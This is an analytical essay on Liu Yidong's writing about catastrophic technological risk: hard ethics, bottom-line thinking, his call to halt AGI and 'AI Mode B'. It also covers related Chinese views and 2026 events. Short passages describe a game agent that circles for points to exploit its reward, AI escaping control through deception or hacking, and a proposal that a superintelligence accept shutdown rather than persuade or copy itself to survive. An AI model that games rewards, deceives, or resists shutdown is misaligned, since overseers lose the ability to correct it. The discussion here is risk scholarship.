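In his tenth gap, Liu says other scholars describe growing dangers and call for cooperation without examining why safeguards fail. He says Ulrich Beck, the German sociologist who introduced the theory of the risk society in 1986, never asked which risk was greatest and settled on climate change. This is unfair to Beck, who wrote at length about nuclear, chemical and genetic hazards. Beck also used the idea of "organised irresponsibility" to explain how institutions can all follow their rules while nobody is held responsible for the result. Liu Yidong's ally Liu Xiaoting describes modern risk as reflexive, meaning that development produces its own dangers, which is close to Beck's theory.

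Liu calls Europe's programme of "responsible research and innovation" a failure because it did not start by identifying the most irresponsible research. He adds that Europe moved on to open science while the problem grew worse. The programme's main purpose was to involve the public and consider consequences early in all publicly funded research, rather than to prevent catastrophe. But Liu is right that a voluntary approach cannot reach people who choose not to take part.

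Liu praises Nick Bostrom's work on defining and classifying existential risk, but objects that a 2017 report from Bostrom's circle, *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance*, recommended international cooperation without questioning the Western economic model. This is true, but the report offered practical advice to diplomats and is a poor basis for judging Bostrom. Liu knew that Bostrom took the danger seriously, because in 2015 he had quoted Bostrom's estimate of at least a 20 per cent chance of human extinction this century. Bostrom's 2019 paper on the vulnerable world also examines the institutional weaknesses that Liu says foreign researchers ignore.

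Liu treats the American researcher Seth Baum as typical of those who think global catastrophes are unlikely but severe, a view Liu dismisses as commonplace. But the passage he quotes comes from an article by Grant Wilson, who wanted an international treaty on emerging technologies. Liu overlooked how close this was to his own proposal. He also approvingly quotes Baum and Anthony Barrett as saying that nobody has made a major breakthrough in reducing such risks.

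Liu's most useful criticism is that there are too few people trained in constructive technology assessment to apply it to every dangerous technology before one causes a disaster. This approach, in which social scientists help shape a technology from its beginnings, may work for ordinary risks. He wants scholars to ask whether a remedy can work in time as well as whether it is right.

### Hard ethics and rewards for safety

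Liu's main remedy is "hard ethics" (硬伦理), a compulsory worldwide code with five elements.

1. **Forbidden zones and lifetime bans.** Safety comes first. Anyone who breaks the code may never again work in the field or publish results.
2. **Licences.** Specialists in high-risk fields such as synthetic biology and gene editing need a licence from a national or international authority, which can revoke it.
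3. **Tracing codes.** Every text, photograph or video of high-risk research carries a code that proves its author has a licence. Platforms delete anything without a valid code.
4. **One set of laws.** The United Nations and other bodies create uniform laws and ethical rules for the whole world.
5. **Ethics inside research.** Science gains the value dimension that Liu proposed in 2000, and society sets a ceiling on the total amount of major technological risk.

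The lifetime ban addresses a real problem, since He Jiankui returned to research after leaving prison in 2022. The tracing codes are less convincing because they control publication, and a terrorist has no need to publish. An unlicensed scientist who discovered a danger also could not warn anyone through the usual channels. The scheme needs the agreement and joint action that Liu, in describing his ninth gap, says people cannot manage, and he doesn't explain how governments would overcome this.

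Liu does see that good ideas are not enough. Discoverers win prizes even when their discoveries lead to disaster, while people who prevent disasters get little. He therefore returns to his 2007 book's proposal to pay generously for safety work, which he calls a "distribution revolution". He doesn't say where the money would come from or how to measure a catastrophe that did not happen. Higher pay would also give people who work on safety more reason to exaggerate the danger.

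### When decision-makers face a problem

In February 2020 Liu published a four-quadrant model of when leaders face a problem and when they avoid it. When events move slowly, leaders can leave the consequences to their successors, so avoidance may be shrewd. When events move fast, the consequences reach the leaders themselves, so facing the problem serves both them and the public. Liu thinks technology now changes so fast that everyone alive will share the consequences, including the rich, who can move away from pollution but can't use their money to escape an engineered plague.

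Liu's own example, Covid-19, fits the model badly. The mayor of Wuhan admitted in January 2020 that the city had not released information in time, and within weeks the city and the province had new Party leaders. Many Western governments also delayed for weeks. The model depends on what leaders expect, and leaders often misjudge how fast events are moving. Liu himself says destructive knowledge accumulates gradually until a sudden disaster, so leaders may go on avoiding the problem until it is too late.

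### Bottom-line thinking and the cost of delay

Since experts disagree about the danger and waiting for agreement takes too long, Liu wants governments to use "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), which means identifying the worst outcome they must avoid and acting as if it could happen. They would then decide whether to develop a technology based on whether people can control its harms, however large its benefits. He still proposes this in his 2024 article as the way out of endless discussion. Zhou and Peng, by contrast, make balancing benefits against risks a basic principle of biosecurity.

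To support the rule, Liu cites an argument from a newspaper article he wrote in 2018. He argues that if the pessimists are wrong, they will at most have delayed progress, but if the optimists are wrong, disasters will follow and humanity may lose its last chance to save itself. He thinks a delay of a few decades matters little to a species with a long future.

A delay of a few decades matters a great deal to people who are ill now. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that Covid-19 vaccines prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in their first year. Several of those vaccines depend on recombinant DNA, which Liu lists as destructive knowledge. A pause that long after scientists developed the technique in the 1970s could have left the world without those vaccines.

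This brings probabilities back into the argument, though it doesn't defeat it. If a pause would result in 20 million deaths and the disaster would kill all eight billion people, the pause must lower the chance of disaster by more than 0.25 percentage points to save lives on average. A much smaller reduction is enough if future generations also count. In 2003 Bostrom argued on utilitarian grounds that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. So Liu may well be right about some technologies, but someone has to estimate how much a pause would reduce the risk. A pause could even increase it, by delaying defences or by leaving development to those who refuse to stop.

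### The Western model and China's rise

Liu blames the Western market economy for most of this. He says it sacrifices the environment through extensive development, safety through extensive innovation, and both through extensive competition. He criticises Silicon Valley for building first and asking forgiveness later, and the United States for leaving a missile treaty with Russia in 2019 and raising its military budget. He ends the article by hoping that China's peaceful rise will help humanity develop safely. Other Chinese scholars share this hope. *从中国式现代化看科技重大风险全球治理* (2024) ("The Global Governance of Major Technological Risks from the Perspective of Chinese Modernisation") argues that Western modernisation is fundamentally flawed and that China's culture of harmony offers the way forward.

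Liu's account of competition doesn't support the contrast. In 2020 he wrote that every state, from its own standpoint, favours having nuclear weapons. In 2015 he described all present innovation as extensive and said that developing countries were also pouring money into risky technology. His standard example of the fault, the polluting township enterprise, is also Chinese.

Chinese policy experts often reason as Liu Yidong's theory of competition predicts. Ding and colleagues recommend that China build a multi-level biodefence system as relations with the United States worsen. Liu Peipei, Jiang Jiafu, Lu Hao and colleagues (2023), in *加快推进生物安全能力建设，全力保障国家生物安全* ("Accelerating Biosafety Capacity Building to Ensure National Biosecurity"), also speak of a bottom line, but they mean national security. Zhang Haibo, in *重大风险治理* ("Governance of Major Risks"), describes Chinese risk governance shifting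 its focus from social security to public safety and then to national security. Liu Yidong, by contrast, wants governments to put human security first.

Liu could have made a better case for China by pointing out that it has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and that a centralised government might stop dangerous research faster than a democracy in which many groups hold a veto, a weakness he criticises in the United States. But a country that stopped alone would still fear its rivals. The South China Morning Post opinion piece *Climate change, nuclear catastrophe, out-of-control AI* describes Washington and Beijing as racing to build deadlier weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put China's nuclear arsenal at about 320 warheads in 2020 and 600 in 2025. Liu's account of competition explains this increase better than his hopes for China do.

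## AI in Liu's warnings, 2020 to 2026

In 2020, AI was one of several technologies that worried Liu. He expected rival states to build newer weapons for the same reasons that they build warheads. In his article of that year, his objection to deterrence covered AI and nanotechnology weapons as well as biological ones, because he thought none of them needed scarce materials. He listed strong AI, meaning machines with humanlike general intelligence, after synthetic biology and gene editing among the fields that should require a licence. He mentioned robots twice in passing, writing that bad people, extremists and robots would use dangerous technology to give orders and do harm, and that advanced technology lets robots as well as ordinary people make enormous mistakes. He did not explain how a robot would come to do either.

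He also saw AI as part of the remedy. Under "hard ethics", his compulsory worldwide rules for research, AI systems would help find and delete publications that lacked a valid tracing code.

His point about materials applies less well to AI than to biology. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips. Very few factories can make these chips, and the United States has restricted their export to China since 2022. Copying a finished model takes no scarce material, although running a large one still takes expensive hardware. So Liu's claim applies best to published or stolen models.

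### How AI became the opening case

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following March, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking developers to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed it. In an interview with Shen Qiusha (2023) for the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao*, Zeng said that companies were rushing into large models but few discussed how to prevent the risks. Zeng also said that a six-month pause was worth trying but too short.

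Liu responded with three articles in 2024, each of which began with what he called the "AI explosion" (AI大爆发). He also turned an earlier warning about technology into a more definite one about AI. In 2020 he wrote that if technology does ten thousand good things, they may not offset one bad thing. In *人工智能B模式* ("AI Mode B", 2024), he wrote that if AI does ten thousand good things, they cannot offset one act that causes extinction.

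Destructive knowledge was one of Liu's keywords in 2020, but he left it out of the keywords and abstracts of all three 2024 articles.

### Bottom-line thinking and Liu Dachun's reconsideration

Liu published the first of the three, 底线思维与科技审度 ("Bottom-Line Thinking and the Reconsideration of Science and Technology"), in the journal *Philosophical Analysis*. He argues there that the AI explosion and the feeble response to it reveal a flawed Western model of development, a fragile society and weak scholarship. Together these make the gaps in humanity's defences more obvious, and they have already brought people into a "high-risk society". (His Chinese abstract blames the "Western" model. The English version has "mainstream", so a reader of the English alone would miss whom he is accusing.)

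As a solution, Liu Yidong proposes bottom-line thinking, which would let governments act while experts still disagree. For the content of policy, he draws on the philosopher Liu Dachun's idea of the "reconsideration of science and technology" (科技审度). Liu Yidong had already praised this idea in 2020 as a third attitude to science, alongside defending it and criticising it.

Liu Dachun (2025) explains the idea in English in *Reconsideration of Science and Technology*. He sees limits in both scientism, which defends science as reasonable, and anti-scientism, which attacks it as harmful to the modern world. He draws on Marx's analysis of science and technology to propose a framework of several complementary values. It would, for instance, balance instrumental rationality, which concerns efficient means, with value rationality, which concerns the ends worth pursuing. He wants science to interact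 with ethics, religion, art and faith.

Reconsideration appeals to Liu Yidong because he had wanted to add a value dimension to science since 2000, and because it lets him attack the direction of AI research without seeming hostile to science. He takes from it openness to different views, decision by consensus, and the old Confucian advice to grasp both extremes and use the middle (执两用中).

But the two parts of his proposal can lead to different conclusions. Bottom-line thinking applies when people disagree, and under it a single catastrophic possibility decides the question. Reconsideration includes all sides and looks for agreement. On whether to build machines more intelligent than people, the middle position is presumably to build them carefully, while the bottom-line position is to stop. Liu could reconcile the two by putting a halt first and a long deliberation afterwards. This would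 fit his view that the fundamental cure is a transformation of science itself, which nobody could finish quickly.

In the article, Liu also says he wants China to lead, though not by the old methods. He hopes the new model will speed up the building of a "world science centre", a phrase that Chinese policy writers use for China's ambition to become a leading scientific power.

### The call to stop AGI

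In August 2024 Liu called for a halt to the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and other "windfall innovations" in a *Studies in Dialectics of Nature* article titled 应急伦理治理：叫停研发AGI等暴利创新是当务之急, roughly "Emergency Ethical Governance: Stopping the Development of AGI and Other Windfall Innovations Is the Most Urgent Task". Many writers use "AGI" for machines that match people across most kinds of mental work, but Liu means machines that surpass them.

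He starts by asking why everyone is rushing to build AI if its outlook is so worrying. His answer is that AI is a "windfall innovation" (暴利创新), one that promises enormous profits. The profits attract firms, competition pushes those that would rather wait to join them, and others follow the crowd. He also blames bad habits of thought, such as reasoning from past experience, seeing only the benefits, staying inside one's own field and trusting to luck. Another cause he gives is an "Adam Smith trap", presumably the assumption that people who pursue private profit will end up serving the public.

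The concept of windfall innovation improves on Liu's earlier idea of extensive innovation, which he said in 2020 made up the main part of Western innovation in science and technology. Windfall innovation is a narrower class, and it gives a reason to expect safety to be neglected most where the potential profits are largest.

Liu's boldest claim is that AGI is a new species rather than a new tool. He therefore thinks it is wrong to say that AGI will start a fourth industrial revolution. If he is right, the fact that people kept control of steam engines and computers is little reason to expect that they will control AGI, and rules about proper use do not address the main danger.

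Calling AGI a species doesn't show that it would behave like one, though. Animals compete and reproduce because evolution shaped them to, and a machine could be very intelligent without either drive. Wang Yanyu, a younger colleague of Liu's at the Institute, had offered a more useful test four years earlier. In 人工智能风险研究 ("Research on the Risks of AI"), Wang (2020) set aside the idea of a machine that becomes conscious and decides to control people, as more philosophical than scientific. Wang worried instead about a system that could change its goals or form new ones, and then act on them. Wang listed seven routes to such a system, including machines that improve their own code and machines that learn from each other.

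One of Wang's examples of lost control is an agent that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game. The agent learned that it could score more by circling than by finishing the race, and it kept circling even though its boat caught fire and hit others. It had developed no new goals and was still pursuing the score its designers had given it. People can lose control of a system by describing badly what they want, whether or not the system resembles a species.

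As a remedy, Liu proposes "rescue governance" (抢救式治理), under which human life and human rights come first and a safety objection is enough to veto a project. He also proposes testing whether an AI system does good, but this conflicts with the fifth gap on his 2020 list, that less skilled people cannot detect dangers that more skilled people create. If AGI surpasses people, its human testers would be less skilled than the system, and one with bad aims might pass. The veto is more robust because officials can use it before anyone builds the system.

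### AI that assists people

Liu's third article of 2024, "AI Mode B", offers an alternative to AGI. Liu calls the present approach Mode A. Its developers try to make machines more intelligent, with AGI as the goal, and he says this has brought the probability of doom to between 10 and 50 per cent. Under Mode B, developers would try to make machines better at assisting people, and the goal would be "artificial assistance" (人工辅能).

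His range is higher than most specialists' estimates. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for a study published in January 2024, and the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. Liu's argument depends little on the number, since bottom-line thinking leads to the same conclusion whether the risk is 5 or 50 per cent.

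The economist Erik Brynjolfsson made a similar proposal in "The Turing Trap" (2022), mainly because he feared that machines that imitate people would take away workers' bargaining power, whereas Liu's reason is human survival. Mode B addresses the danger of a machine that acts by itself but does less to stop people from misusing it. A better assistant would also be more useful to a poisoner, and this is the kind of temptation Liu described in his "magic ring" dilemma. So Mode B would still need something like his licences and bans.

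Mode B is also hard to reconcile with the call for a halt. Liu advises the great powers to compete in existing areas while adding a cultural dimension to the technological one and taking the lead in culture. If the existing areas include AGI, this advice keeps the race going. If they don't, a country that follows the advice gives up what its rivals most want, and Liu's account of competition implies that it will be afraid to do so.

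He ends by asking the authorities to review original work relevant to Mode B, fund the people behind it and make them academic leaders, because he considers them good at research that crosses many fields. This applies his programme of open evaluation to AI, and Liu himself would be an obvious candidate for such support.

### Spreading, producing and escaping

AI could lead to a ruinous disaster by spreading dangerous knowledge, by producing new dangerous knowledge, or by escaping human control. Liu puts the least weight on AI spreading such knowledge. In 2020 he worried that destructive knowledge spreads easily, but he blamed the internet for that, and his comments on AI were about weapons passing into the wrong hands.

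Liu claims that AI can produce destructive knowledge. Wang traces the claim to Liu's 2002 article on the runaway growth of knowledge, and illustrates it with a method that researchers presented at a US Department of Energy meeting in 2018, which used AI to find nearly 6,000 unknown viruses. Those viruses live in bacteria, so the example shows that AI can discover things quickly, but not that it can design a human plague.

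By 2024 Liu's main claim was that AI itself could escape control. In "AI Mode B", AI carries out the extinction-level act, and as a new species it has interests of its own. Liu had been moving towards this claim for some time. Wang credits him with the view that AI can endanger people before it surpasses them in every respect, and cites a 2019 article for the idea that machines could beat people at strategy and use that skill to do harm. A system that is better than people only at deception or hacking could do great damage even if it were worse than a child at other things.

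The three dangers need different arguments. Liu's theory of destructive knowledge suits the production of knowledge very well, because an AI that does research speeds up the growth of knowledge, which he already thought nobody could stop. The theory helps much less with escape, because the irreversibility of knowledge doesn't show what goals a machine will have. It does apply to the techniques for building AGI, which would themselves be destructive knowledge if AGI is as dangerous as Liu thinks, but he would have to show separately that it is.

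### Readers, and other Chinese answers

Wang discusses Liu's AI argument in the most detail and agrees with nearly all of it. His agreement is weak evidence of wider influence, because their 2020 papers came out of the same Institute project and appeared in the same journal issue. Wang also adds a case that supports Liu's doubts about ethics. In July 2018 about 2,400 researchers signed a declaration against lethal autonomous weapons. Two months later Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia opposed formal negotiations on such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva.

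Liu's English abstracts use different terms for major technological risk, which can't have helped foreign readers find his work. He calls it "huge scientific risk" in 2020, "catastrophic risks of S&T" in two of the 2024 articles and "significant scientific risk" in the other. Someone who searched for one of these phrases would miss the articles that use the others.

A year after "AI Mode B", the same Yanbian University journal published a different answer to the danger. Yang Qingfeng (2025) proposed that a superintelligence should treat human beings as ends and therefore shut itself down when people order it to, without trying to talk them out of it or copying itself to survive. Liu would rather nobody built a machine that might not obey such an order.

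Zeng Yi is closer to Liu, and speaks to a larger audience. In an interview with a *People's Daily* commentator, excerpted in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng argues that it is better to slow down and lay a foundation for safety than to seek quick success. Like Liu, Zeng thinks the danger differs in kind from that of earlier technology and that competition makes it worse. But Zeng regards AGI as a tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence and has broad uses, and thinks only superintelligence, which surpasses people in every respect, resembles a living thing. Zeng's case for delay would therefore allow much of the research that Liu wants to stop. Zeng also hopes that a superintelligence could develop empathy and moral intuition of its own, because training it on human feedback will probably not be enough. *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*,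 which Zeng wrote with Guan and two others, argues for clear red lines to prevent AI from threatening human existence. Zeng's position is easier for a government to adopt than Liu's because the government can keep the profitable tools, but it depends on being able to tell when a tool is about to become a superintelligence.

### Can developers choose which knowledge to produce?

Liu's theory rests on his claim that society, under the present model of development, cannot let knowledge grow while holding back the dangerous part. AI developers now face this problem, and three events in 2026 are relevant to it. This report, not Liu, connects them to his claim.

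In February, Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some had help from AI models and the rest had only the internet. About 5 per cent of those with AI help completed the core set of tasks, against about 7 per cent of those without it, and the difference was not significant. The result fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about tacit knowledge, and suggests that the path from knowledge to use is slower than Liu assumes. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the models are now more than a year old. The trial shows that some dangerous knowledge may do little harm for a time even when novices have access to it, but it doesn't test whether anyone can hold knowledge back.

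Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried to hold knowledge back. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and The Next Web reported in October that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. That doubled the failure rate but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over the model's predecessor, which had scored 33 per cent. Most of the skill evidently came with general ability in programming and reasoning. One would expect this from Liu's short-bridge principle, since people (and apparently models) can reach forbidden knowledge from the permitted knowledge next to it. Moonshot then released the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so others can train it on what the company left out. One test of hacking can't show how filtering would work in biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge may be more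 specialised and easier to separate.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. This supports Liu's old claim that AI can produce dangerous knowledge, although weak encryption would be "destructive" in his sense only if the damage were ruinous. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

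The companies' restraint shows that competitors can agree to keep a discovery quiet, which is hard to explain if scientists race for priority as Liu describes. But they made this choice about what to publish after the knowledge already existed. Two groups had found weaknesses independently, so a third may well do the same, especially now that it knows there is something to find. A delay could still help, because the weaknesses do not affect the newer American encryption standards, which both companies plan to adopt in the first half of 2027. Secrecy will protect everyone else only if they can switch before someone else finds the methods.
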